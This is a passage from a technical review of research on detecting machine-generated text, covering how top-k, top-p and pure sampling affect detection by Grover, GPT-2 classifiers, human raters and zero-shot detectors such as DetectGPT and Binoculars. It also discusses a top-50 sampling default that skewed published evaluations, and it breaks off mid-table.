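where $C_\alpha$ is a constant. For prose, *α* is close to 1, which makes the exponent close to 0. With the value of 1.11 that they measured for stories, the exponent is −0.10, so cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. For code *α* is 1.5 and the exponent −0.33. The drift in real models shrank with size at roughly these rates, although three datasets are few for testing the relationship.

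In the simplified model, the drift comes from rare tokens, which is why cutting off the tail corrects it. Cao and colleagues also restate the trade-off: truncation lowers the entropy of generated text but makes human text less probable under the model. They prove that a sampler could avoid this trade-off by adjusting each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it is likely to be. This is impractical because it requires an accurate predictor of that uncertainty. The trade-off therefore holds for the samplers people use, but it is not mathematically necessary.

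*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found almost no exposure bias. It trained a transformer on Wikipedia and had it continue either its own text or human text of the same length. If reading its own output hurt the model, it should have written better continuations of the human text. The ratio between the two quality scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 for openings of 20 to 60 tokens. Scrambling the words in a human opening raised the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.10. The model seemed able to recover from small errors. But these openings were much shorter than a news article, and the drift in the other studies builds up over hundreds of tokens.

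### The settings that are hardest to detect

If both traces matter, detection should be hardest somewhere between pure sampling and heavy truncation. Zellers and colleagues found this when they varied *p* for Grover-Mega's articles. Detection accuracy was lowest when *p* was between about 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the detector (0.92 to 0.98 in the proceedings version).

*MAUVE* (2021), a paper on measuring how closely generated text resembles human text, tested the same generator with a separate Grover-Mega detector trained for each sampling method. Accuracy was 97.3% on pure samples from Grover-Mega and 88.7% at *p* = 0.96, so truncation roughly quadrupled the error rate. The paper also found a dip outside news and Grover. On stories by a GPT-2 model, a different detector was right 78.1% of the time under pure sampling, 68.6% at *p* = 0.95 and 75.2% at *p* = 0.9.

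The value of *p* that made generated text hardest to detect was considerably lower for BERT-Large than for Grover-Large, a model of almost the same size. Zellers and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT models language differently from Grover and cannot tell where the nucleus ends. Lowering *p* reduces the drift but enlarges the missing tail, and a detector that cannot recognize the missing tail responds only to the reduced drift.

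The explanation is plausible, but besides cutting off more of the tail, a lower *p* makes the remaining text more predictable. BERT may be worse than Grover at detecting that too, since it does not normally predict text from left to right. In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) found that truncation leaves traces that can be detected without knowing which words were in the nucleus. They generated news articles with Grover at several values of *p* and trained small classifiers to identify the value used for each article. When the values were 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, a classifier that ignored word order was right 55% of the time and a transformer 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. With more widely spaced values (0.95, 0.85 and 0.75), both were right about 70% of the time.

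A classifier that ignores word order cannot determine which tokens were outside the nucleus at each point, because that depends on the preceding words. It must be detecting a general shift in vocabulary. Tay and colleagues also included human articles in some tests, and their classifiers separated these from Grover's with over 90% accuracy.

### Does Grover know where the tail is?

Zellers and colleagues argue that Grover detects its own articles better than other models do because it is "the best at knowing where the tail is". A detector can find the edge of the nucleus more easily when its probabilities are similar to the generator's.

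Several results fit this explanation. GPT-2 and Grover have the same basic design, yet at 355 million parameters Grover beat GPT-2 by 9 points at detecting Grover-Mega's text. The difference in BERT's hardest setting also fits. The Grover team cites earlier work in which a detector built from GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, was also better than BERT-Base at separating human text from text by a GPT model. The perplexity figures in *MAUVE* are also consistent with a missing tail. Under GPT-2 Large, human news articles had a perplexity of 15.4 and Grover-Mega's articles at *p* = 0.96 had 14.8. The detector was still right almost nine times out of ten, even though the two sets of articles had almost the same average predictability.

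Other results suggest that the missing tail is not the main signal. Text sampled without truncation has no missing tail, but the Grover-Mega detector recognized it more reliably than truncated text. Truncation must therefore remove more evidence of machine generation than it adds, at least at top-p settings near 0.96.

Grover-Mega was right 99.8% of the time on text from Grover-Base, while Grover-Base was right 90.0% of the time on its own text. This is hard to explain by the missing tail alone, because Grover-Base's own probabilities define that tail and no other model should identify it better. The larger model evidently detects the smaller one's mistakes, and this helps more than having the exact probabilities that set the cutoff.

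Grover also falls far short of what a test for the missing tail could achieve. Even at *p* = 0.98, such a test would make almost no mistakes on 500-token articles, whereas Grover-Mega mislabels about 1 article in 12. Grover may detect the missing tail only roughly, as one clue among several.

Shared weights are another possible explanation for Grover's advantage. The detector started from a copy of Grover saved after 700,000 training steps, and the generator was the copy from step 800,000. Zellers and colleagues chose the earlier copy to keep the overlap small, but a NeurIPS reviewer doubted that it was minimal, since one copy is a slightly older version of the other. Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because Grover also did better than other detectors when the detector and generator were of different sizes and so had no weights in common. Those models were still trained on the same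 articles in the same way, so the detector may recognize many of the generator's patterns, both in the tail and outside it.

Grover can also detect text from models whose nucleus it was not trained on. After training only on Grover's articles, it detected news by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy. Its success depends on the kind of text, though. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes tests in which researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing. Grover labeled only a small percentage of the resulting texts as machine-written, though it correctly labeled nearly all the human ones.

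In the same report, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that does not generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 detector of equal size. This is evidence against the idea that the generator is always the best detector. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), a survey, suggests that RoBERTa did better because it reads in both directions. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Zellers and colleagues that a model that reads from left to right is best at detecting the traces.

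A NeurIPS reviewer summed up the claim as "it takes a thief to catch a thief" and pointed out that the paper tested it only with Grover. A direct test would train two generators of equal size separately on the same articles and turn each into a detector. Each detector would classify text from both generators, at *p* = 1 and at *p* = 0.96. A model's advantage on its own text should be much larger at 0.96 than at 1 if it came from encoding its own tail of rare words, and should be present at both settings if it came from shared weights. A third generator, trained on different news, would show how much the advantage depends on the training data.

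Small edits could better isolate the effect of the missing tail. A researcher could make two copies of an article written with top-p sampling and replace the same token in each. The first copy would get the most likely token outside the nucleus, and the second would get the least likely token inside it. These tokens have nearly the same probability, so the copies would be about equally predictable. If the detector relies on the edge of the nucleus, its score should change much more for the first copy than for the second.

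### The case for releasing generators

Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping a generator secret leaves others with little protection if the generator itself is the best defense against its output. They also suggested that sites hosting news scan articles with such models, as video platforms scan uploads, and that people check the results because a detector might flag real news.

In *Why We Released Grover*, an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient, Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for publishing the model. First, Grover was not yet dangerous, because its articles were easy to detect and a propagandist would still need people to steer it. Second, anyone with money could copy it, since the data and training for the largest version had cost about $35,000. Third, research on defenses requires access to the models, because researchers cannot study a generator properly if they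 can only submit prompts. The team published the smaller models in June 2019 and gave Grover-Mega to more than 30 research groups that applied for it. Zellers conceded that the team had made up these release rules on its own, and called for shared norms, such as letting reviewers vote on whether to publish a model.

OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-2, releasing its four sizes one at a time between February and November 2019. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the largest version, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to consider misuse before publishing. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's staff accepted that releasing generators helps detection, but objected that it also enables misuse and that no defense is impenetrable.

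RoBERTa's success weakens the case for release more directly. Training it as a detector required samples of GPT-2's output but not the model itself, and OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 in May 2019, six months before it released the largest. Publishing output can therefore provide some of the protection without releasing the model, but a fixed set of samples cannot cover every sampling setting or every topic on which an attacker might fine-tune it.

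Another objection is that a detector of machine text does not detect lies. The summary of the NeurIPS reviews noted that the paper risked confusing "fake text", which a computer wrote, with "fake news", which is untrue. An automatic report of a basketball game can be accurate, and people write most disinformation themselves. On the project's website, *Grover* (2019), the team acknowledged that Grover was "not a panacea" and might do worse in practice than in their experiments, and that missed fakes and false alarms both have serious consequences.

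In September 2019, the team dropped the application form and let anyone download Grover-Mega, because other large language models were public by then. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 two months later, after monitoring public forums and finding talk of misuse but little sign that anyone was attempting it, though highly skilled groups would have been harder to observe. Mind Matters' *New AI Can Create—and Detect—Fake News* (2019) describes a harmless early public use of Grover, a marketing agency's demonstration blog full of bland articles, but wrongly names the agency as Grover's creator.

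## Classifiers and human raters tested on the same GPT-2 text

Ippolito and colleagues asked classifiers and people to judge whether the same passages were written by GPT-2 or by a person, so their results can be compared directly. The paid raters who read Grover's articles, by contrast, scored quality and did not have to guess who had written them. The re-test of GLTR's rank buckets was a small part of Ippolito and colleagues' study, first published as *Human and Automatic Detection of Generated Text* (2019). Most of the generators in this section date from 2019, and current models write far more convincingly. The accuracies describe models of that period, but the comparisons between sampling methods are more likely to apply to newer ones.

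Ippolito and colleagues used the texts from the re-test: 250,000 passages from GPT-2 Large for each of the three sampling settings and 250,000 human excerpts from the web. They discarded texts shorter than 192 tokens, which left a little over 200,000 of each kind for training. They then cut the texts to ten lengths between 2 and 192 tokens.

GPT-2 generated each passage either with no prompt or from a single word of human text. A longer prompt would have changed the task into judging how well a passage follows its opening. The team trained 60 separate copies of BERT-Large, one for each combination of sampling setting, length and prompt type.

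The table gives results for 192-token passages that began with one human-written word. "Word counts" is a logistic regression on how often each token occurs. "Total probability" labels a passage by whether its probability under GPT-2 is closer to the average for machine text or for human text. The last column gives results for students who had seen ten examples beforehand.

| Setting | BERT accuracy (%) | BERT AUROC | Word counts (%) | Total probability (%) | Students (%) |
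|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 88 | 0.99 | 79 | 61 | 64 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.96 | 81 | 0.89 | 60 | 63 | 77 |
| Pure sampling | 79 | 0.92 | 59 | 65 | 71 |

### Accuracy by length

BERT's accuracy on top-p and pure samples rose from about 55% on the shortest passages to about 80% at 192 tokens. Top-k text was much easier to detect. Accuracy for top-k text generated from a one-word prompt was about 65% at two tokens, over 80% at 16 and 88% at 192.

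Without a prompt, the BERT classifier had nearly 90% accuracy on top-k text after only two tokens. GPT-2 always starts from the same state when it has no prompt, so top-k sampling always picks the first token from the same 40 candidates, while people begin texts with thousands of different words. BERT could learn these 40 candidates from the training examples, which makes this the simplest case of the missing tail. When each passage starts with one human-written word, the candidates vary between passages, and accuracy at two tokens drops by about 25 points.

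The prompt made little difference for top-p sampling. With no prompt, the nucleus for the first token holds 3,075 tokens, so a passage can start in almost any way a person would start one.

Top-k text also has a more limited vocabulary. Its 500 most common tokens make up as much as 80% of the text, while human text, top-p text and pure samples all need at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share. This explains why plain word counts detect top-k text 79% of the time, but top-p text and pure samples only about 60%. Ippolito and colleagues cite earlier work in which *k* had to be about 1,000 before the smallest GPT-2 used rare words as often as people do.

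### What the raters noticed

The first group of raters, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, did no better than chance even on the longest passages. More than 70% of their "definitely" votes were for "human", although half of the passages came from GPT-2.

Ippolito and colleagues then recruited 22 university students and went through ten examples with them as a group. One machine-generated example was a film item that moved from a Batman film to spilled coffee and *The Seventh Seal*. The students saw the first 16 tokens of a passage and guessed whether a person or a machine had written it. They then saw twice as much text and guessed again, continuing up to 192 tokens. The test set had 150 human passages and 50 from each sampling method.

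Most students began with "possibly human" and changed their minds only as the passage grew. They took longer to settle on "machine" than on "human". Their accuracy rose with length and averaged 71.4% at 192 tokens. Among the ten students who judged the most passages, accuracy ranged from 58% to 85%. Two randomly chosen students agreed on only 59% of passages.

The students did worst on top-k text, which BERT detected best. Ippolito and colleagues explain that people quickly spot a misused word or a contradiction, but a generator that only uses likely words seldom misuses one. People are much less sensitive to slight overuse of common words, which a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of examples detects well. At least two students thought a person had written a fluent, bland passage about art academies, while the top-k classifier correctly labeled it as machine text. At least two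 mistook a rambling but genuine web post about children's costumes for machine text.

Top-p text at 0.96 does not fit this pattern. The students identified it 77% of the time, compared with 71% for pure samples, though the difference could be chance because each figure rests on about 150 judgments. BERT did about as well on top-p text as on pure samples. The evidence for a trade-off between fooling people and fooling machines therefore comes from one setting, *k* = 40, which truncates much more heavily. Ippolito and colleagues suggest that *p* would have to be much lower than 0.92 before people found the text clearly more human than pure samples.

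Garcés Arias and colleagues later found that how hard a text is to detect poorly predicts how good it seems to readers. People's advantage in spotting mistakes has not lasted. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), which had players of a game guess the sentence where a machine took over, cites tests in which raters reached at most 62% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 and did no better than chance on its successor, GPT-3.

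### The gap between BERT and the ideal detector

If the nucleus holds 96% of the probability at every step and the model is calibrated, an ideal test that checks for tokens outside the nucleus misclassifies about one in 5,000 passages of 192 tokens. BERT misclassified about one in five. The ideal test would match BERT's 81% accuracy with 24 tokens. Even if people went outside the nucleus at only 3% of positions, the ideal test would still be right more than 99.8% of the time, so calibration errors cannot account for the difference.

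The ideal test uses GPT-2's probabilities, but BERT has only the words. In the earlier example, a sampler at 0.96 can write "fur" but not "leg" after "licked its". Both are ordinary words that make sense there, so the text doesn't show which one the sampler excludes. To use the missing tail, BERT would have to work out GPT-2's ranking of the whole vocabulary at each position and add up the probabilities from the top. It could memorize the 40 possible first tokens of unprompted top-k text because their context never changed, but almost every later context occurs only once in the data.

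More training data would probably not have closed the gap. Zellers and colleagues raised Grover's accuracy at detecting its own articles from 92% to as much as 98% by adding training examples, but BERT already had about 40 times as many training texts as Grover had in the main test.

### Transfer between sampling methods

The classifiers' behavior on text from settings they had not trained on is better evidence of which cues they used. The table shows accuracy at 192 tokens from the first version of the paper, and later figures differ slightly.

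| Trained on | Tested on top-k (%) | Tested on top-p (%) | Tested on pure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 87.6 | 57.7 | 42.5 |
| Top-p | 78.8 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Pure | 48.5 | 62.0 | 79.3 |

Two of these accuracies are below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. Ippolito and colleagues also report the average probability of being machine-generated that each classifier assigned to the texts in each test set. Half of every test set is human text, so the accuracy and this average give a rough estimate of how often the classifier flagged each kind of text.

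| Trained on | Human text flagged (%) | Top-k flagged (%) | Top-p flagged (%) | Pure flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 26 | 100 | 41 | 11 |
| Top-p | 18 | 75 | 80 | 74 |
| Pure | 4 | 2 | 29 | 63 |

Each classifier's rate for human text comes out the same, to within a percentage point, from all three test sets, as it should. A figure caption in the paper swaps the errors of the top-k and pure classifiers, which does not fit these averages. The top-k classifier had an AUROC of 0.99 but an accuracy of only 88% because its threshold for flagging text was too low. It caught essentially all top-k text but also flagged a quarter of human texts.

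The classifier trained on top-k text flagged pure samples less than half as often as human writing. It had evidently learned to associate a high share of likely words with machine text, and pure samples contain more unlikely words than human text does. The classifier trained on pure samples learned the opposite and flagged hardly any top-k text. In OpenAI's notes on its own GPT-2 detectors, Clark, Radford and Wu also report that pure samples were less probable under GPT-2 than real text, and top-k samples were more probable.

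The classifier trained on top-p text gives the best evidence about the missing tail. It flagged 74% of pure samples as machine-generated, almost as many as the 80% of top-p texts. Pure samples contain tail words at the full rate, so a classifier that relied mainly on their absence would have labeled most pure samples human. The features BERT learned from top-p text must therefore be largely present in pure samples too.

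Classifiers trained on text from all three settings together averaged 72.5% accuracy on pure samples, 74.4% on top-p text and 88.1% on top-k text. These averages come from five separately trained classifiers, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less, so the large differences in the transfer table are not noise.

### Why top-p text was no easier than pure samples

BERT's accuracy was two points higher on top-p text than on pure samples, but its AUROC was lower (0.89 against 0.92), so it separated top-p text from human text slightly less well overall. If the missing tail were the main cue, top-p text should have been much easier to detect, because pure samples have no missing tail.

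But Holtzman and colleagues found that truncation also brings the perplexity of GPT-2's text back close to the human level. A classifier that looks for surprising words therefore loses most of its evidence, and the classifier trained on pure samples caught only 29% of top-p texts.

Accuracy probably stayed level because GPT-2's text has other regularities, which remain after truncation at 0.96 and which BERT uses when surprising words are scarce. The missing tail is unlikely to have made up for the scarcity of surprising words, since the top-p classifier also flagged 74% of pure samples, which keep the tail.

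Repeated phrases may help distinguish machine-generated text from human writing. In *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Gallé, Rozen and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 continue passages from 100 popular books in Project Gutenberg's free e-book library. They then searched the whole collection of texts for phrases of at least 20 characters that occurred three or more times, such as "In the latter part of the". Machine continuations contained far more of these phrases than human ones, under both pure and top-p sampling, although single-word frequencies were almost the same.

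Gallé and colleagues used the repeated phrases to pick out texts that were probably machine-written, then trained classifiers on those texts, with no labeled machine examples. Of the 5,000 texts they ranked most suspicious, over 90% were machine-written when GPT-2 Large used top-k sampling with *k* = 10, and over 80% when it used top-p sampling at 0.8. The repetition shows up only across thousands of texts, so a classifier can learn it from its training data, but a person reading one document can't see it.

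### OpenAI's detectors

OpenAI tested detectors on text from all four sizes of GPT-2 for *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The simplest was a logistic regression on single words and pairs of adjacent words, with more weight on words that are rare across the collection. Clark and colleagues report its accuracies.

| Size of GPT-2 (millions of parameters) | Pure sampling (%) | Top-k, *k* = 40 (%) |
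|---|---|---|
| 117 | 88.3 | 96.8 |
| 345 | 88.9 | 95.2 |
| 762 | 77.2 | 94.4 |
| 1,542 | 74.3 | 92.7 |

Pure samples became much harder to detect as the model grew, while top-k samples became only slightly harder. A larger model makes fewer mistakes, which helps pure samples pass as human, but top-k sampling cuts off the same number of tokens whatever the model's size.

Clark and colleagues found that truncated text uses too few proper nouns and too many pronouns, and they attribute part of the higher detection rate to this shift. A sampler that can rarely begin an unusual name will write "he" or "they" more often. The detector finds this trace of truncation in the overall mix of words, without needing to know which tokens were available at each position.

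Their second detector labeled each text by its total log-probability under GPT-2. GPT-2 detected its own top-k text 81.8% of the time, less often than the word counts did. Ippolito and colleagues got only 61% from a similar test, perhaps because their passages were shorter. The smallest GPT-2 model detected the largest model's top-k text as well as the largest model did. Total probability evidently picks up a general preference for likely words, which any GPT-2 model can measure. Because it ignores the edge of the nucleus, it doesn't test Zellers and colleagues' idea that a generator is best at locating its own tail.

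These detectors were less accurate on short and unfamiliar texts. Accuracy was about 15% lower for documents of 500 characters, the length of a long paragraph. When OpenAI fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the word-count detector's accuracy on top-k text fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. The reviews' shorter length caused about half of the drop.

OpenAI's best detector, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, identified text from the largest GPT-2 about 95% of the time. BERT reached only 81% on top-p text, but the figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used another classifier and did not cut its texts to 192 tokens. As in the study by Ippolito and colleagues, top-p text was the hardest to classify, and detectors trained on it transferred best to other settings. Transfer remains a weakness, and *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found that modest changes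 in sampling settings can defeat much newer detectors.

OpenAI wrote when it released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 that 95% accuracy was not enough for a detector to be used on its own. In an update a few months earlier, it had estimated that a deployed system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. If one text in a hundred is machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of machine texts and flags 5% of human ones, about five of every six texts it flags will be human. If it catches 99.9% of machine texts and flags 0.1% of human ones, about one in eleven will be.

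### Recognizing the settings from the text

Tay and colleagues, whose classifiers could tell values of *p* apart in Grover's articles, also varied *k*, prompt length and model size. They used Grover to generate a matching article under every setting for each of about 90,000 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They then trained five kinds of small classifier to identify the setting. The table gives the best result on each task.

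| What varied | Values | Best accuracy (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 55 | 33 |
| *p* | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 70 | 33 |
| *p* | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 60 | 20 |
| *k* | 10, 20, 30 | 56 | 33 |
| *k* | 10, 30, 50 | 64 | 33 |
| *k* | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Prompt length (tokens) | 10, 50, 100 | 46 | 33 |
| Prompt length (tokens) | 10, 20, 30 | 35 | 33 |
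| Prompt length (tokens) | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 24 | 20 |
| Size of Grover | Base, Large, Mega | 44 | 33 |

Sampling settings were easier to detect from the text than model size or prompt length, and settings far apart were easier to tell apart than neighboring ones. Averaged over the ten tasks, a linear classifier that ignores word order was right 47.9% of the time and a transformer 48.7%, so word order added almost nothing. Five values of *p* were easier to separate than three of the same values, which is odd and suggests treating the exact figures as approximate. Tay and colleagues tested no value of *p* above 0.95, where the tail is thinnest.

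*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) showed how to recover a system's top-k and top-p settings by querying it, which suggests companies cannot easily keep them secret.

Tay and colleagues reported over 90% accuracy in separating human articles from Grover's, which may be too high. Pu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Mystery of Artifacts in Machine Generated Text*, also used Grover and CNN/*Daily Mail* articles, but matched each machine text to a human one of nearly the same length. A transformer trained from scratch then did no better than guessing. That model may have failed to learn, since a version pretrained on general text (RoBERTa) was 92.9% accurate.

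Pu and colleagues then damaged the texts in various ways and retrained RoBERTa each time to find out which features of the text showed that a machine had written it. The Grover texts were generated with top-p sampling at 0.95 and averaged about 366 tokens.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 92.9 |
| Only the rank of each token under Grover | 92.2 |
| Each token's first occurrence only | 87.8 |
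| Text without common function words | 85.1 |
| Tokens in random order | 83.0 |
| Only the parts of speech | 60.6 |
| Only common function words | 58.4 |

Pu and colleagues found the ranks alone almost as useful as the words, although rank buckets had given Ippolito and colleagues an AUROC of only 0.56 on top-p text. Pu and colleagues kept the exact ranks in order and gave them to a much stronger classifier. It still mislabeled about one text in 13, whereas a direct test for tokens outside the nucleus would make almost no errors at that length. Like a bucket, an exact rank does not show whether a token was inside the nucleus.

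Across their three collections, which also included Chinese novels and Reddit stories, Pu and colleagues found that the classifiers' evidence came mainly from which words occur together and from the more frequent part of the vocabulary. This weakens the idea that detectors work by noticing that rare words are missing, but does not settle the question, because a common word can still be in the tail of the distribution for a particular context, as "leg" is after "licked its".

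## Detectors that need no training, and an error in how they were tested

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *DetectGPT* that trained detectors tend to overfit to the texts and models in their training data. Zero-shot detectors avoid this because they need no training. Most of them assume that a language model gives lower probability to human word choices than to its own. Truncation makes this true almost by definition, because it stops the generator from picking unlikely words. For several years it was unclear whether the assumption also holds without truncation, because a software default had truncated text that researchers believed was sampled from the full distribution.

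### Scoring a text against the model's own choices

Average surprise alone is a poor score because it depends on the text's subject. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) note in *Log-Likelihood, Simpson’s Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text* that the next word of a poem is harder to predict than the next word of a chemistry textbook.

DetectGPT therefore compares each text with altered versions of itself. A second model, which fills in blanks, makes many of these versions by replacing some of the words. The detector subtracts the average log-probability of the altered versions from that of the original, then divides by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities. Altering a machine text usually lowers its probability more than altering a human text does, because the generator had already picked likely words. *DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023)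 applied the same idea to word ranks and raised the average AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02. Both methods are slow because they need many altered versions of each text; Su and colleagues used 50.

Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no altered versions because the next-token distribution already lists the alternatives. Its score for a token *w* is

$$s(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{text so far}) - \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{text so far}) \log P(v \mid \text{text so far}).$$

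The sum is the average log-probability of a token drawn from the model, which equals the negative of the entropy. The score is therefore the entropy minus the token's surprise, and it is positive when the writer picked a likelier word than the model would on average. The table shows the score for "The cat sat on the", where the entropy is 1.63.

| Word | Probability | Surprise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
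| mat | 0.42 | 0.87 | +0.77 |
| floor | 0.21 | 1.56 | +0.07 |
| sofa | 0.14 | 1.97 | −0.33 |
| bed | 0.09 | 2.41 | −0.78 |
| table | 0.06 | 2.81 | −1.18 |
| roof | 0.04 | 3.22 | −1.59 |
| moon | 0.03 | 3.51 | −1.87 |
| treaty | 0.01 | 4.61 | −2.97 |

Under pure sampling, the average score is exactly zero in every context. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the last three words, which have the lowest scores, and the average rises to 0.16. Top-k sampling with *k* = 3 raises it to 0.38, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.46. Truncation always raises the average because every token it removes is less likely than every token it keeps.

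Fast-DetectGPT adds up the scores and divides the total by its standard deviation. For 100 positions like this one, pure samples would average 0 and top-p text about 1.9. If human writers matched the model's probabilities, the AUROC would be about 0.94, while a test for words outside the nucleus would reach 0.9999 on the same texts. Averaging over all the words loses information, because a few likely words can cancel out a "roof" that the generator could never have written.

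*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) introduces Binoculars, a detector that uses a ratio instead of a difference. The numerator is the total surprise of the text's tokens under one model. The denominator is the surprise expected under that model if a second model had picked the tokens. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The two models are usually a base model and its instruction-tuned version. If the same model is used for both in the cat example, the ratio averages 1 for pure samples and 0.90 for top-p text. In the paper's tests, Binoculars caught over 90% of machine-written news, creative writing and student essays at a threshold that flagged one human text in 10,000.

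### The top-50 default

Kempton and colleagues discovered the testing error with DMAP. Pure samples should give a flat histogram, but text that several well-known studies described as pure samples gave histograms with the shape that top-k sampling produces. The studies had used the Hugging Face library, a standard tool for running open models, which at the time applied top-k sampling with *k* = 50 by default.

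The error affected most of the leading papers on zero-shot detection, including those that introduced DetectGPT, DetectLLM, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, as well as the RAID benchmark. Other researchers then reused the faulty texts. Kempton and colleagues call the error an innocent mistake that was very easy to make. A year earlier, Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall had warned in *TempTest* (2025) that at least three papers contained it.

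The published figures in *DetectLLM* fit this account. Su and colleagues report sampling at a temperature of 1, which should mean pure sampling. They also tested top-k sampling with *k* = 40 on four of the same models. The table gives DetectGPT's average AUROC across those four models.

| Human texts | Temperature 1 | Top-k, *k* = 40 | Top-p, *p* = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.911 | 0.913 | 0.927 |
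| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.840 |
| Stories | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.942 |

The first two columns are nearly identical, as expected if the "temperature 1" text came from the top 50 candidates. The third column is also odd, because top-p sampling at 0.96 removes fewer of the words humans use than top-k sampling at 40 does, and so should be harder to detect. If the default top-50 limit was active there too, both limits applied at once, which would explain the higher scores.

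#### The re-run

Kempton and colleagues repeated the detection experiments with the default on and off. They used three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B) and the same three kinds of human text. Each model continued the first 30 tokens of a human text with 150 tokens of its own. The detectors used other models to compute their scores, as they would have to if the generator were unknown. The table shows AUROC for news articles continued by Llama-3.1-8B and the average over all nine combinations of model and text.

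| Detector | News, top 50 | News, pure | Average, top 50 | Average, pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.825 | 0.325 | 0.864 | 0.405 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.702 | 0.200 | 0.795 | 0.289 |
| DetectGPT | 0.606 | 0.408 | 0.626 | 0.416 |

All 27 scores for pure samples were below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.325 means that Binoculars rated the human text as more machine-like than the machine text in about two pairs out of three.

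Pure samples from one base model are surprising under another's probabilities, often more so than human writing, as with the pairs of base models that Kempton and colleagues compared using DMAP. Pure samples average a score of zero only when the detector uses the generator's own probabilities.

Reversing the detector's verdicts would turn 0.325 into 0.675, but Kempton and colleagues reject this fix because the direction of the test is part of the method. A reversed detector would fail on truncated text and on text from chat models, and someone with a text of unknown origin could not tell which version to apply.

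The re-run is the most direct evidence so far that truncation can make text detectable, since only the sampling setting changed. It does not show that the detectors respond to the missing tail itself, because they measure average predictability, which truncation also raises. The original results still hold for top-50 text. The failure concerns base models, while most people use chat models.

The error also affects conclusions drawn from RAID, because the benchmark's "pure samples" from open models may be top-50 text. GLTR caught 83.9% of the chat-model text with that label, but this is now weaker evidence that truncation played no part in detection. Still, keeping only the top 50 candidates probably removes little from a confident chat model's distribution.

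The *TempTest* paper also warns that some studies compared machine texts of 200 or 300 tokens with human texts that were typically much shorter. Several detectors' scores shift with length, so part of the apparent separation between the two may have come from length alone.

### Detection across 37 sampling settings

In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida took 2,000 human texts from RAID and had Llama-3.2-3B, a base model, write a counterpart to each under pure sampling and 36 other settings. Their pure samples had a perplexity of 38, compared with 5 to 16 for top-k sampling with *k* between 10 and 100, so the top-50 default seems to have been off.

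They tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT under favorable conditions, using the generator itself and its instruction-tuned version to compute the probabilities. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3. The table gives the results for top-p sampling.

| *p* | Perplexity of the text | Fast-DetectGPT (AUROC) | Binoculars (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.968 | 0.996 |
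| 0.7 | 3.9 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 0.940 | 0.993 |
| 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.890 | 0.973 |

Both detectors became less accurate as *p* rose from 0.7 to 0.9 and the text became less predictable. On top-k text, Binoculars scored 0.992 with *k* = 10, 0.954 with *k* = 50 and 0.919 with *k* = 100. These scores follow the exclusion rates (the amount of human vocabulary that truncation removes) that Garcés Arias and colleagues measured on other models. The rates are about the same for top-k sampling at 10 and top-p sampling at 0.8, and for top-k sampling at 50 and top-p sampling at 0.9, and Binoculars scored similarly within each pair. Exclusion rates therefore predict detectability by Binoculars fairly well across both sampling methods, although they did not for the two-feature classifiers of Garcés Arias and colleagues.

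When the generator was set to choose unlikely words more often, AUROC fell far below 0.5, in the worst cases almost to zero. Dubois and colleagues suggest a second threshold for Binoculars, so that it also flags text that is too surprising. This would work only where human and machine scores do not overlap, and it could also flag unusual human writing.

They also looked for what predicts a detector's success. Across the settings, AUROC correlated at about −0.9 with the average entropy of the model's predictions over the text, for both detectors. Its correlation with the total variation distance between the model's original and altered distributions was close to zero. A setting that changes the distribution a great deal can make text easier or harder to detect, depending on whether it favors likely or unlikely words.

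#### Training on mixed settings

For comparison, Dubois and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers, each on text from one setting, and tested them on the others. They also trained one on a mixture of all the settings. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the settings in each group.

| Trained on | Tested on top-p (%) | Tested on pure (%) | Tested on all settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
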